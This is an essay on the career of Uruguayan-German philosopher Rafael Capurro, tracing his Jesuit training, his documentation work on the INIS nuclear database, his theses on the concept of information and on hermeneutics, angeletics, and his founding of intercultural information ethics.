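# The career of Rafael Capurro, from Montevideo to information ethics in Stuttgart

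## From Montevideo to documentation work in Karlsruhe, 1945 to 1975

Rafael Capurro, born in Montevideo in 1945, is a Uruguayan philosopher who made his career in Germany and helped establish information ethics as an academic field. According to *Rafael Capurro*, a profile by Steiner Verlag, one of his publishers, he was a professor in Stuttgart from 1986 to 2009, founded an international centre and a journal for the subject, and won the Joseph Weizenbaum Award of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology in 2021. He is also known in library and information science, where Bawden and Robinson wrote a chapter on the field's basic concepts around his treatment of them.

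Information ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people produce, store, share and use information. These questions came up first in libraries and databases, and later on the internet and in AI. In *Ensayo autobiográfico en diálogo con Prof. Rafael Capurro*, a talk to Brazilian information scientists, Capurro (2010) described existing morality as the object of information ethics. The field is therefore distinct from a code of conduct. For example, the rule that librarians keep borrowing records secret is part of morality, and people who study information ethics ask why the rule holds and whether it should bind a search engine.

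Documentation is the profession of indexing and retrieving specialist literature. A documentalist describes individual articles and technical reports so that a chemist or an engineer can find them. The profession later became part of information science. In Germany, documentalists and librarians got on badly. Capurro first called the relationship a "tension", then corrected himself and said there had been hatred.

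Hermeneutics is the philosophy of interpretation. Its central claim is that understanding always starts from what the interpreter already assumes. Readers can revise these assumptions as they read, but they can't start without any. The older form of hermeneutics was a theory of how to understand texts. The German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer widened it into an account of how people understand themselves and their world.

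The habilitation is the German qualification, earned after the doctorate, that gives the right to teach a subject independently at a university. Candidates normally write a second thesis for it.

### School and the Jesuit order

An independent library record, KrimDok's *Capurro, Rafael 1945-*, confirms Capurro's birthplace, birth year and profession. Almost all the evidence for his education before Germany comes from his own accounts, chiefly *Life in Translation*, a memoir on his website written in the third person. These accounts agree on the main points, though their dates sometimes differ by a year.

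Capurro spent ten years at a school of the Marist Brothers, a Catholic teaching order, and the last two years before university at a Jesuit school. The curriculum followed the French lycée, with four years of French and two of English. He chose to learn German as well, and asked for lessons from one of the German Marists who had left because of Nazism. He also chose to attend a private institute for lectures on Freud and Indian mythology and for Latin and Greek. German was an unusual choice in Montevideo, but he later needed it for his philosophy studies and then for his application to train in Germany.

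Capurro joined the Jesuits straight from school. His memoir dates this to 1963, but *Anécdotas*, a later collection of his reminiscences, dates it to the end of 1962, when he was 17. The order's training consisted of two years as a novice, two of humanities, three of philosophy, two of teaching in a school and four of theology, followed by some specialisation. Capurro went through the first three stages and left before the school teaching.

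The novitiate, at Punta de Rieles outside Montevideo, tested whether a young man was ready for religious life. It included a month of hospital work and a month of the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the order's founder. After the novice master met a homeless family in the street, the novices collected money and materials and built them a house. The Second Vatican Council had just opened in Rome, and Capurro remembers those years as a time when the Catholic Church was letting in fresh air.

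In 1965 and 1966 Capurro studied humanities at Padre Hurtado, near Santiago de Chile. The classical programme covered Greek, Latin, rhetoric, art history, European and Latin American literature, biblical theology, anthropology and methods of literary interpretation. He wrote essays on Sophocles' *Oedipus Rex*, on Romanesque and Gothic columns, and on a novel by Julien Green. At weekends the students built small wooden houses in the shanty towns. After hearing a talk by a member of the Little Brothers of Jesus, a French congregation, he got permission to work in a wood factory for some weeks. He reports, without giving an answer, that fellow students from Bolivia and Peru often asked why they had to learn classical Greek when they were going to preach in Quechua and Aymara.

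### Philosophy at the Colegio Máximo

Capurro's memoir does not cover 1967. From 1968 to 1970 he studied philosophy at the Colegio Máximo, a large Jesuit college in San Miguel, Buenos Aires Province, that belonged to the Universidad del Salvador. The first year covered logic, ancient philosophy, psychology and the philosophy of biology. The second, by far the heaviest, covered medieval, modern and contemporary philosophy, ethics and social ethics, epistemology, metaphysics, cosmology, philosophical anthropology and philosophical theology, with seminars on atheism and on God in Heidegger's thinking. In the third year, students wrote papers and a thesis and took a general examination called *Universa Philosophia*, "the whole of philosophy". Capurro's average was 9 out of 10.

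His seminar papers reflect his interests better than the timetable does. He wrote on Marx's criticism of Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*, truth as a value in Augustine, the concept of mystery in Saint Paul, and the hermeneutic problem of the criterion by which a piece of language has meaning. He assisted the lecturers in anthropology and epistemology and reviewed books for *Stromata*, the journal that the San Miguel faculties had published since 1937. Capurro says that digital technology was absent from his philosophical studies.

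His academic mentor for all three years was Juan Carlos Scannone (1931–2019), an Argentine Jesuit with a doctorate from Munich. Scannone had written his dissertation on the early works of the French Catholic philosopher Maurice Blondel (1861–1949), and it came out as a book in 1968, the year Capurro arrived. Capurro also wrote about Blondel in his thesis for the licentiate, the degree that completed the course, on the meaning of practice in Blondel's main work, *L'Action* (1893).

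Blondel starts from the claim that nobody can avoid acting, since even refusing to choose is a choice with consequences. He then examines what people want, from private pleasure to family and country, and argues that none of these satisfies the will, which always aims at more than it gets. He concludes that people can't avoid the question of whether there is something beyond the natural world. On this view, philosophy has to start from what people do and can't be limited to what they think. Capurro gives the subject of his thesis but not its argument, so tracing particular later ideas of his to Blondel would be speculative.

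In the decade after the Cuban revolution, the Jesuits were setting up centres for social research and action, and outside the seminar room the students of philosophy and theology talked politics and argued about Marxism and Christianity. The philosophy of liberation was taking shape in the same years. Its proponents held that Latin American philosophers should start from the poverty and dependence around them instead of treating European problems as universal. Scannone and the Argentine philosopher Enrique Dussel organised seminars and conferences on it. They still drew heavily on European philosophers, including Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the close description of how things appear in experience), Heidegger, and Emmanuel Levinas, whose *Totalité et infini* (1961) makes the encounter with another person the source of ethics.

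Capurro watched this movement from close by, but he does not present himself as one of its creators. He says he took phenomenology and hermeneutics from his training. His next plan, a doctorate under Scannone on the concept of time in Hegel and Heidegger, fits those interests better than it fits liberation philosophy. He had already begun the formal procedure for the degree.

He never wrote it, because he left the order. Capurro dates his departure to 1971 and credits the help of Franz Jalics, his spiritual director, who taught theology at the college. In the 2010 talk he gave the year as 1970. The later date is more likely. In his 2021 preface to *Informação*, the Brazilian edition of his dissertation (Capurro, 2026), he ties his departure to the licentiate, which he completed early in 1971. Elsewhere he speaks of eight years as a Jesuit, which roughly fits his joining at the end of 1962.

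Capurro continued to draw on his religious formation. On a visit to Munich some years later, he told the Jesuit theologian Karl Rahner that he used Rahner's essay on mystery and his writings on human nature and angels as a framework for thinking about digital technology. Capurro says he arrived in Europe with a great load of Jesuit learning on his back.

### The nuclear documentation centre

In the 2021 preface, Capurro calls his move from humanistic philosophy to digital technology a leap, but he leaves a step in between out of the memoir. He told his Brazilian audience that after his time with the Jesuits he worked for a year in the documentation centre of a scientific commission in Buenos Aires. The director had good German contacts, and a scientific exchange between the two countries offered Capurro a place to study documentation in Germany. He already had experience in the field, and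 the German he had learned in Montevideo made him an obvious candidate. His account doesn't suggest that he went to Germany in search of a philosophical problem.

Capurro flew to Europe in December 1971. For the next two years he took the theoretical courses of the Lehrinstitut für Dokumentation, a training institute in Frankfurt, and did his practical work at the Zentralstelle für Atomkernenergie-Dokumentation (ZAED), the nuclear energy documentation centre on the campus of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. His CV lists a diploma from Frankfurt in 1973 and a post at ZAED in 1974 and 1975. He had planned to go back to Buenos Aires after the two years, but Juan Perón's return to Argentina in 1973 brought political trouble, and Capurro stayed in Germany.

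ZAED started in 1957 at the Gmelin Institute, according to *Fachinformationszentrum (FIZ) Karlsruhe*, a page on the history of the profession from the technical university in Hamburg (TUHH). *Documentation in the Field of Atomic Energy*, an early article in the trade journal *Atomwirtschaft*, describes a new West German clearing house, presumably ZAED, that followed foreign, mainly American, procedures. By the time Capurro arrived, the centre also had a larger job as the West German partner in the International Nuclear Information System (INIS). Its successor, FIZ Karlsruhe, states that it has represented the country in INIS from the start.

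INIS is a bibliographic database of the world's literature on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Todeschini (2010), in *The International Nuclear Information System (INIS)*, a history of its first forty years, gives the dates: the agency's governors approved the system in February 1969, and the first products appeared in May 1970. It began with 25 members. (Capurro's memoir has 127 member states at its creation, which must be a later figure.)

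Todeschini begins his account of the origins of INIS with the agency's statute, which obliges it to encourage the exchange of nuclear information. Capurro begins his with the Sputnik launch of 1957, which showed the Americans how little they knew about Soviet science, and with a 1963 report to the US government by a panel under the physicist Alvin Weinberg. He adds that because the Soviet Union also contributed to INIS, the West could find out what researchers in Eastern Europe were doing in a field of military importance. The two accounts are compatible. American and Soviet consultants were already discussing such a system in 1966, and both sides had a reason to want it.

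The design was new for its time. No central staff could read everything in every language, so each member country processed its own publications and the IAEA checked and merged the results. Capurro (1985), in *Tasks, Organisation and Activities of the Fachinformationszentrum Energie, Physik, Mathematik GmbH*, a lecture on ZAED's successor, divides the documentalists' part into four operations:

- cataloguing, which records the author, title and source of a document;
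- classifying, which puts it in a subject category;
- indexing, which attaches the terms under which people will search for it;
- abstracting, which summarises it.

Everyone had to index with the same vocabulary, the INIS Thesaurus. The IAEA launched it in 1971, according to its *International Nuclear Information System (INIS)*, so it was only months old when Capurro started.

In the early years much of the remaining work was manual. According to the IAEA, member states posted paper documents to Vienna, where staff photographed them onto microfiche, checked the incoming descriptions and combined the descriptions into a single computer-readable file. The file went back to the members as magnetic tapes and as a twice-monthly abstracting journal, *INIS Atomindex*. A physicist could scan the relevant pages of the journal or, in many countries, receive a printed list of new publications from a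 national centre, which searched the tapes for matches to a "profile" of the physicist's interests. About 35 countries received tapes, according to an early IAEA account. West Germany was one of the bigger contributors, and by the mid-1980s it supplied about a tenth of the input, according to Capurro.

This work could bother someone with Capurro's education. An indexer handling a report on corrosion in a reactor's cooling circuit, for example, has to decide what the report is about before anyone has asked for it. A metallurgist would look for it under corrosion and a regulator under safety, and they would learn different things from the same pages because they come with different questions. This raises the question of whether the information is in the report or only comes about when somebody with a question reads it. A student of hermeneutics would recognise the problem at once, and Capurro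 had written a paper on the meaning of language only a few years before.

That is a reconstruction, though, and Capurro's own explanation is plainer. In the 2021 preface, he writes that he was working in scientific information, everybody was talking about the coming information society, and he "simply wanted to know" what information was. Information was certainly a current topic. In 1974, his first year as a regular employee, the federal government began a programme to promote information and documentation, which led three years later to the merger of ZAED into the new FIZ Karlsruhe.

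Capurro got little help from philosophers. When he mentioned that he might write a dissertation on information, somebody told him that it "is not a philosophical concept". He places that remark in the early 1970s, but in the 2010 talk he dated his philosophical interest in the question to around 1975, so perhaps he had the idea for a while before he acted on it. He also wanted to close what he describes as a kind of split in those years between his philosophical education, in Husserl, Heidegger and Gadamer, and his technical work. He had contacts at the University of Düsseldorf, where the philosopher Norbert Henrichs was building a bibliographic database of philosophy. Capurro began a doctorate there on the concept of information in 1975 and finished it in 1978.

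## The two theses on information

Henrichs supervised the thesis, and Capurro passed the doctoral examination in 1978 with the grade *magna cum laude*. The publisher Saur published the thesis the same year as *Information*. In 320 pages, *Information* (Capurro, 1978) traces the word and the ideas behind it back to Latin and Greek, to give the concept a foundation.

Capurro went back so far because he thought scientists couldn't clear up the confusion over "information" by themselves, since they all took the concept for granted. Around 1930, telecommunications engineers had turned the word into a technical term that left out what messages mean. Scientists in other fields then adapted the term to their own needs. By the 1970s there were many definitions that had little to do with one another, or with ordinary speech, where information is roughly what somebody tells you.

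Capurro took his clue from Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a German physicist turned philosopher, who pointed out that the Latin verb *informare* means to shape something and, by extension, to form something in the mind. In Weizsäcker's view, modern scientists had rediscovered an old truth in new terms, Plato's *eidos* and Aristotle's form. Weizsäcker had only sketched this history, and Capurro set out to document it.

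### Form in matter and form in the mind

*Eidos* is the look of a thing and also its essence, which makes it the kind of thing it is. *Morphe* is its shape. Capurro adds a third Greek word, *typos*, the mark that a stamp or a blow leaves. In Latin all of these became *forma*, and *informatio* is the act or result of giving something a form.

Roman authors applied the word to physical things. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the Cyclopes "inform" a thunderbolt with their hands, and the scholar Varro uses the same verb for the way a foetus takes shape. They also applied it to people. Cicero mentions the arts that usually "inform" the young in their humanity, and the Christian writer Tertullian calls Moses the *informator*, or educator, of his people.

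Capurro argues that the two uses belong together, though a modern reader would probably take the second as a metaphor. In both, a form that belongs to one thing comes to exist in another. In an image from Plato and Aristotle, a signet ring pressed into wax leaves its shape but none of its gold. Aristotle explained that the senses likewise receive the form of a thing without its matter. Augustine borrowed the image and called seeing *informatio sensus*, the informing of the sense.

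Thomas Aquinas often used the word in both senses in the thirteenth century. Capurro and Hjørland (2003), in *The Concept of Information*, cite a count of 66 occurrences of the noun in his works and 454 of the verb. For Aquinas, form and matter together make up an individual being, and the intellect comes to know things by taking in their forms. He held that informing requires something that already exists and can receive a form, so God's creation of the world out of nothing is not a case of informing.

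The link from Greek to Latin is better supported in some places than in others. Cicero translated *prolepsis*, Epicurus's term for a notion that people have before any experience, as *informatio*, and a later translator used *informo* for the Greek verbs "to learn" and "to persuade". These Greek words are related to *eidos* and *morphe*, but the connection depends partly on Capurro's interpretation. He worked from the entries in the *Thesaurus Linguae Latinae*, a large scholarly dictionary of ancient Latin, rather than from a few passages that suited him.

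### How the older meaning disappeared

In *Past, present, and future of the concept of information*, a later overview in English, Capurro (2009) describes the objective meaning, giving form to something, as obsolete in modern times, leaving only the communicational meaning, telling somebody something. The change took centuries. English speakers from the fourteenth century on used "information" for the moulding of a mind or character, and Descartes in the seventeenth still wrote of ideas that "inform" the mind.

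Capurro and Hjørland offer an explanation that they call plausible. Medieval university philosophers had explained natural things by their forms. Once the new empirical scientists gave up such explanations, they had little use for the idea that forms "inform" matter. The word survived in descriptions of the mind. Empiricists such as John Locke wrote that the senses inform us, which at first meant that the senses shape us and later that we receive reports from them.

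The moral sense faded as well. From the middle of the eighteenth century, German authors used *Bildung* for the formation of a person and kept *Information* for passing on knowledge. Lawyers had long used the word for obtaining knowledge and recording it in writing. Capurro relates the biologists' concept of information to the old sense of shaping an organism, so that sense may not have disappeared as completely as his summary suggests.

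Capurro couldn't find a classical word for information in the modern sense of news among the ancestors of *informatio*, so he added an excursus on *angelia*, Greek for "message". The word belonged to the language of public life, of rulers and contests. It has no etymological connection with *informatio*, but it works much like the modern word, because it describes a situation in which something new happens and someone sends a messenger to tell a receiver. *Angelia* could also mean both the act of announcing and the thing announced. The excursus takes up only a few pages, but decades later it became the starting point of his theory of messages.

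### A definition for documentalists

Capurro condensed the result into the formula "information = determination of form". The "of" is deliberately ambiguous, because he wanted one concept to cover both a form shaping something and a person identifying a form. The form of a door key, for example, determines the brass, since the notches turn a blank into that particular key. A locksmith who reads the notches determines the form by working out what it is.

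Capurro held that information is a logical category that relates the form in the object to the form in the mind, not a third kind of thing alongside matter and mind. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), had said that information is neither matter nor energy, and the philosopher Gotthard Günther had turned this into a metaphysical principle. Capurro found an ally in the Soviet philosopher Arkady Ursul, who defined information as "reflected diversity", meaning the differences in one thing that correspond to differences in another.

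Applied to information science, this gives documentalists a practical definition of information as knowledge that exists in documents and that a user can access and use. Capurro calls this knowledge potential information until somebody takes it in, and actual information afterwards. An uncatalogued report that nobody can find doesn't qualify, and neither does knowledge that an expert has never written down.

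The definition fits the work at ZAED so well that Capurro could perhaps have reached it without studying the concept's Greek origins. Some information scientists identified information with the document, and others with the change in the reader's knowledge. The history adds a reason not to choose between these views, as Capurro held that each described half of the concept.

### The searcher's prior understanding

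From 1980 to 1986 Capurro worked at FIZ Karlsruhe as personal assistant to its scientific director, Werner Rittberger. In those years he wrote his second thesis, *Hermeneutik der Fachinformation* ("Hermeneutics of Specialist Information"). Unlike his first thesis, it starts from a person with a question. Alber published it in 1986.

Capurro argues that a searcher's question already depends on what they understand and are trying to do, and that the indexers chose the terms with their own assumptions. A list of results informs the searcher only once they have interpreted it in light of their problem. He therefore objects to the simple view that a database fills a gap in the searcher's knowledge.

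For example, an engineer at a power station might find cracks in the tubes of a steam generator. She has seen corrosion before and blames the water, so she searches the database for reports indexed under both "stress corrosion" and "water chemistry". She gets 40 records and judges 30 of them relevant. Information scientists call this share, here 75%, the precision of the search.

Then she reads in one abstract that tubes from one manufacturer cracked while tubes from another, in the same water, did not. She now suspects that the way the tubes were made caused the cracking. Only 4 of the 40 records deal with manufacturing, so precision falls to 10%, though the database and the list have not changed. She searches again under "heat treatment" and finds reports that her first question had excluded.

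Philosophers call this back and forth between assumption and text the hermeneutic circle. The engineer's first assumption was wrong, but she couldn't have typed a query without one. The example also answers the worry that hermeneutics makes everything subjective, because she had no control over what was in the abstract, and reading it corrected her assumption. The indexers' assumptions are harder to correct. If none of them had thought manufacturing worth indexing, her second search would have failed and she might never have learned why.

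Capurro took the framework from Heidegger, who had argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people understand things first by dealing with them, against a background of purposes they rarely spell out. Medard Boss, a Swiss psychiatrist who ran seminars with Heidegger for doctors, used this to attack the picture of the mind as a capsule containing images of the outside world. If the mind is not a capsule, informing someone is closer to pointing something out in a world both people already share than to simply moving content from one head to another.

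Weizsäcker held that the concept of information applies to forms that are static and repeatable, and that thinking in history goes beyond them. A database can return the same record repeatedly, while the engineer's question changed within an afternoon. In 1980 Capurro visited Weizsäcker at his home in Starnberg, near Munich, with an engineer and two physicists, colleagues who had been reading his work. Capurro published his notes of the conversation in the Uruguayan newspaper *Opinar*.

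Also in 1986, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the Chilean engineer and former minister Fernando Flores pursued similar ideas in a book that used Heidegger to criticise how people designed computer systems. Capurro wrote about the book, and in 1988 he spoke on informatics and hermeneutics at a software development conference in Germany.

In August 1987 Capurro visited Gadamer in Heidelberg. They talked mainly about hermeneutics and information technology, but Gadamer asked whether Capurro had noticed that they had talked for over an hour without either of them using the word "hermeneutics". Capurro is the only source for this story, though he reproduces a note from Gadamer, dated 26 August, thanking him for some verses. He doesn't report whether Gadamer agreed with him about databases.

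The University of Stuttgart accepted the book as Capurro's habilitation, with strong support from Günther Bien, the director of its philosophy institute. Capurro's memoir and most of his CVs give the year as 1989, but one of his reminiscences gives 1990. 1989 is more likely, since he lists the seminars he taught from that year as coming after the habilitation.

### One word in several sciences

Capurro returned to the concept of information in 2003 with the Danish information scientist Birger Hjørland, in a long review for the *Annual Review of Information Science and Technology*. The tone is more sceptical than in his 1978 dissertation. Capurro and Hjørland hold that definitions are more or less fruitful for a given theory, rather than true or false, and that studies of how people have used a term can't settle how to define it now. This concedes the obvious objection to the dissertation,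 which had moved from the history of a word to a definition. The history can still show which distinctions people have lost, but that doesn't mean they have to be restored.

Capurro and Hjørland partly blame authors who define terms to impress for the "conceptual chaos" that one survey found in some 700 definitions of information science. Their example is an equation by the British information scientist Bertram Brookes, in which information added to a structure of knowledge produces a changed structure. Capurro had presented a version of this equation as a serious contribution in 1978, but by 2003 he and Hjørland thought it served only to persuade. They suggest that the focus on information may have misdirected the discipline, and that signs, texts and knowledge might be better concepts to build on. They add that anyone who does use the word should remember that information is whatever is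 informative for a given person.

That advice works for a library but is less helpful in physics and biology, where there may be no person to inform. Capurro had discussed this problem in Vienna in the 1990s with Peter Fleissner and Wolfgang Hofkirchner, who named it "Capurro's trilemma". The word "information" can have the same meaning in every science, related meanings, or unrelated ones, and each option has drawbacks that become clear when the word is applied to a gene, a string of random bits and a news report.

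Suppose first that the meaning is the same. The best candidate is the measure that the American engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, on which a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If the four possible bases at each position in a gene are equally likely, each base carries 2 bits, and a gene of 1,000 bases carries 2,000 bits, the same as 2,000 tosses of a fair coin. A news report that a computer can compress to 2,000 bits carries about the same amount. The measure is useful for storing or sending all three, but it leaves out most of what people want to know about them. A false report can score as high as a true one, and a gene with its bases shuffled scores as high as before, though the cell can probably no longer make a working protein from it.

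The meanings might instead be related, as they are when people call both a person and a diet healthy. Capurro's *A Short Note on the History of the Concept of Information* points out that someone then has to specify which meaning is primary. If it is the news report, a gene "tells" the cell something only in a figurative sense. The economist Fritz Machlup took this view, holding that information is something people tell people and that other uses of the word are metaphors. If the bit string is primary, the meaning of the news report seems optional.

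On the third option, the geneticist, the engineer and the journalist mean unrelated things by "information". Nobody has to explain away the differences, but there can't be a general science of information.

Fleissner and Hofkirchner wanted a unified theory and tried to avoid the trilemma by treating information as something that evolves, with later kinds keeping features of earlier ones and adding new ones. Capurro's own position changed over time. He had ended the dissertation with the claim that a sufficiently formal concept could apply "without problems" to physics, biology, education and documentation, which is close to the first option. In 2003 he and Hjørland suggested selection or interpretation as the common element, as when a cell activates some genes and not others, or a reader picks one story out of a newspaper. But a reader can usually give reasons for the choice and a cell can't,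 so the same trilemma arises over the meaning of "selection".

### From information to messages

In the early 2000s Capurro went back to his excursus on *angelia* and developed it into angeletics, the study of messages and messengers. He and the Australian John Holgate edited a collection on it, *Messages and Messengers* (2011). Angeletics stays within the limits of human life, unlike angelology, the theological study of angels. Its main subject is human communication, though it also covers technical and natural processes.

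Capurro's basic distinction is between messages, which people receive, and information, which they ask for. An engineer who searches a database is asking for information, while an alarm in her control room sends her a message whether she wants one or not. Someone must encode and transmit a message before anyone can interpret it. Hermeneutics deals with the interpretation, and angeletics adds questions about the sending, such as who may send messages, through which channels, and who never hears about them.

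In 2016 Matthew Kelly and Jared Bielby edited *Information Cultures in the Digital Age*, a volume in Capurro's honour. In his contribution, *Understanding the Pulse of Existence*, Flores Morador (2016) writes that few philosophers of information can follow the concept through the classics with Capurro's accuracy and erudition. He also credits Capurro with clearly separating subjective from objective information. This describes Capurro's analysis fairly, but his main conclusion in 1978 was that the two belong together.

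Bawden and Robinson took up the idea of messages for library and information science but doubted that it is the best way to describe physical information. A physicist can calculate how much information it would take to specify the state of a gas, even though the gas has no sender or recipient.

Capurro can reply that angeletics treats human communication as the primary case and includes natural processes by extension, which would be the second option of his trilemma. He was willing to extend the idea a long way, since *Messages and Messengers* includes a chapter by Koichiro Matsuno on carbon atoms as "prime messengers" in the origin of life. Talk of messages seems reasonable for cells that respond to chemical signals, but the doubt seems right about the gas, where such talk adds nothing to the physics.

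The best-known alternative comes from the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who did more than anyone to establish the philosophy of information as a field under that name. Floridi defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. A false news report is therefore not information for Floridi, but for Capurro it is still a message worth studying for its effects. An accurate report lost in an archive meets Floridi's conditions, but it does not meet Capurro's 1978 definition until somebody can find and use it. Floridi's account better explains what is wrong with misinformation, while Capurro's better explains why documentalists are needed.

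In the 2021 preface, Capurro complains, without naming anyone, that some authors seem to think they invented the philosophy of information and ignore what earlier philosophers said about it. He is equally critical of his own dissertation, which he calls metaphysical. He means above all the last chapter, which echoes Hegel and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. In that chapter he tried to fix one general concept behind all the uses of the word "information". He regards the 1986 book as his first step away from that approach.

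His other criticism is that the dissertation relied only on Western philosophy. He began to look into Arabic, Persian and Hebrew sources when he prepared a visit to Iran in 2014, by which time he was also comparing how different cultures think about information ethics. In a 2015 paper for a conference in Vienna, Capurro traced a phrase of Aristotle's about how the mind grasps simple things. In the commentary of Averroes, the twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba, it appears in Arabic as *taṣawwur*. A translator rendered this in Latin as *formatio* or *informatio*, and the theologian Albert the Great quoted it. Some of the Greek background of "information" had therefore reached medieval Europe through Arabic, so the omission affected even the Latin history.

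## The Stuttgart professorship and the International Center for Information Ethics

Capurro began to publish on ethics while still an assistant at FIZ Karlsruhe, with a German paper in 1981. In *Moral Issues in Information Science*, Capurro (1985) answered a critic of that paper and presented his ideas to English-speaking readers. Information scientists had written little about ethics by then, though B. J. Kostrewski and C. Oppenheim had listed some of the profession's moral problems in 1980. In one of these, a broker who searches databases for a fee gets the same request from two clients, one of whom wants the results kept from anyone else.

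Capurro proposed three principles for people who run information services. Accessibility means that specialised information should be available to everyone, within political and economic limits. Confidentiality means protecting data about users, since a competitor could learn from a company's searches what it is working on. Completeness means not misleading users through a biased selection of information. Capurro says that the producer of a database must reproduce data correctly but isn't responsible for whether the data are true. He based his ethics on human freedom, which he understood as people's openness to one another and to the world they share.

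The critic was Stephan Schwarz of the Royal Institute of Technology library in Stockholm, who doubted that anybody could turn ethics into rules. Schwarz said that good people in the profession don't need a code and the "bad guys" won't follow it. The philosopher John Ladd had argued that a code can also make professionals complacent and even cover up irresponsible conduct. Capurro largely agreed, and now described his principles as the results of argument, always open to further argument. But he also went through the codes of practice of EUSIDIC, a European association of information services, and matched the rules to his own principles. One rule, for example, is that online services should keep users' search strategies confidential. This was reasonable, because Schwarz's argument leaves out the many people who want to behave well but don't know what a client is entitled to expect.

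For a more general theory, Capurro turned to the "communicative ethics" of the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who hold that norms have to stand up in open argument among everyone concerned. He added Levinas's warning that a real community can close itself off from the people it excludes. This part of the article is short and offers the broker no practical guidance. It is more relevant to Capurro's later work, in which he worried that people outside Europe and North America were being excluded.

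### Two teaching posts

From 1986 until he retired in 2009, Capurro was professor of information science and information ethics at the Stuttgart library school, later restructured as the Hochschule der Medien (HdM), or Stuttgart Media University. EBSCO's *Information ethics*, an independent reference entry, mentions his 1988 article "Informationsethos und Informationsethik" in its account of the years when the field took shape.

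According to Capurro, he gave seminars every semester and organised workshops on information ethics with his colleague Wolfgang von Keitz and, from 2001, with Petra Grimm. He and Grimm also edited a book series on media ethics.

Capurro was a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer who holds the habilitation but no chair, at the University of Stuttgart from 1989 to 2004. He had taught there earlier, and his 1987/88 seminar on hermeneutics and artificial intelligence followed directly from his second thesis. Of the eleven seminars he lists in his memoir, five deal with computers, information or media. In the others he taught Plato's *Symposium*, Schopenhauer, Ortega y Gasset, and Kant's relation to the mystic Swedenborg. So he continued to work on general philosophy after he took up information ethics, although his professorship was at the library school.

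His contacts in Asia also go back to these years. At FIZ Karlsruhe he had looked after foreign guests, and in 1987, at the invitation of a Chinese delegation, he lectured on German information policy in Beijing and Xi'an. On the same trip he met Liu Xiaogan, an expert on Taoist philosophy, whom he ran into again at Princeton in 1992, when Liu was living in exile. Capurro went to Japan on sabbatical in 1998 and invited one of his hosts, Ryuji Endo, to lecture in Stuttgart on the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy.

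### A network for information ethics

Capurro founded the International Center for Information Ethics (ICIE) in 1999, after von Keitz gave him the idea. It is a network with a website, and membership is free. Its purpose is to let people who teach and study information ethics in different countries exchange ideas and find partners. Other groups already held regular conferences on computer ethics, but Capurro thought the discussion had begun mainly in the English-speaking world.

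According to Capurro (2018) in *ICIE Archive*, the centre's first members were a small group of friends and colleagues, and membership later passed 300. In 2001 the Center for Art and Media (ZKM) in Karlsruhe agreed to redesign the website and help with management. According to Capurro's memoir, Thomas Hausmanninger, a social ethicist at the University of Augsburg, cooperated from the beginning. Mediamatic's *International Center for Info Ethics*, an early description of the centre, dates his part in running it to 2002. He was involved before that, since he and Capurro edited the proceedings of the first symposium, held in Augsburg in early 2001. A second symposium there, in October 2002, dealt with the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology.

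The third symposium, "Localizing the Internet", was the first to concentrate on cultural differences. It met at the ZKM from 4 to 6 October 2004 with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. About 50 people from 18 countries, including Cameroon, China, India and Mexico, discussed how the internet was affecting local communities, older media and economic development. The International Journal of Information Ethics published the proceedings as *Localizing the Internet* (2004).

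Many of the papers were quite concrete. Tatjana Aparac-Jelušić, for example, wrote about the Croatian islands. The small islands had lost three quarters of their population by 1981. She argued that public and school libraries could give the remaining islanders internet access, but many lacked equipment and trained staff.

Capurro opened the theoretical debate with a paper that gave the new field its name. He later wrote that, as far as he knew, it was the first to have "intercultural information ethics" in its title, though Thomas Froehlich's paper for the same symposium was called "Feminism and Intercultural Information Ethics". Charles Ess and Fay Sudweeks had already been organising conferences on culture and communication technology since 1998.

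### The case for an intercultural ethics

Intercultural information ethics compares how different cultures understand moral questions about information. In *Intercultural Information Ethics* (2007), the printed version of the symposium paper, Capurro distinguishes it from several other attitudes. Someone with a monocultural view accepts only one culture's morality as valid. Someone with a multicultural view puts the moralities side by side without comparing them. Someone with a metacultural view claims to know what human nature or reason requires, independently of any culture. Capurro rejects all of these. In his view, nobody can judge moralities from outside, so common principles have to come out of a dialogue in which each side may have to change its mind.

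Capurro doesn't give up on universal principles, but he treats universality as what Kant called a regulative idea, an aim that guides people's efforts though they can never fully reach it. He therefore regards the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a very useful political agreement, not a final statement of moral truth. He warns against relativists who use cultural difference to undermine universal demands, and against universalists who refuse to expose their principles to other cultures.

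Capurro's most detailed example is privacy. *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective* (Capurro, 2005) grew out of an online dialogue with the Japanese scholars Makoto Nakada and Takanori Tamura, who wrote a companion paper, *Japanese conceptions of privacy* (2005). They discussed a homicide in the Japanese city of Tutiura (Tsuchiura). Nakada's students were very interested in the circumstances of the crime, including personal details that many Europeans would consider private.

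To explain this, Capurro draws on Bin Kimura, who argued that the Japanese self is "discontinuous". On this account, a person's identity depends on relationships and situations, so to understand the murderer, people have to know about the network around him. The Japanese authors also distinguish *Seken*, the traditional social world, from *Shakai*, modern society with its Western ideas. Rules that protect an individual's privacy belong to *Shakai* and can seem foreign within *Seken*. Capurro points out in *On Privacy and Intercultural Information Ethics* that the Japanese word for privacy, *puraibashii*, is itself a loan word.

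Europeans, on the other hand, usually think of privacy as protecting a stable and autonomous person. Capurro traces this view to Christianity and to Kant, who held that people have a dignity that things lack. The view has legal consequences in Germany, where the Constitutional Court limited the state's use of personal data in a 1983 ruling on the national census. German lawyers speak of informational self-determination, which roughly means that people should decide what happens to information about them.

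Two legal systems might therefore protect different things under the name "privacy." The Tutiura case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Capurro remarks that Western newspapers, and not only the tabloids, are full of such stories with all the details. If German readers are just as curious about a murderer's family, a different idea of the self may not explain the Japanese students' interest. He also notes that Western ideas of the self are changing as people live more of their lives in networks. He was aware of the danger of stereotypes about East and West, and the comparison explains where moral and legal concepts came from better than it predicts how people behave.

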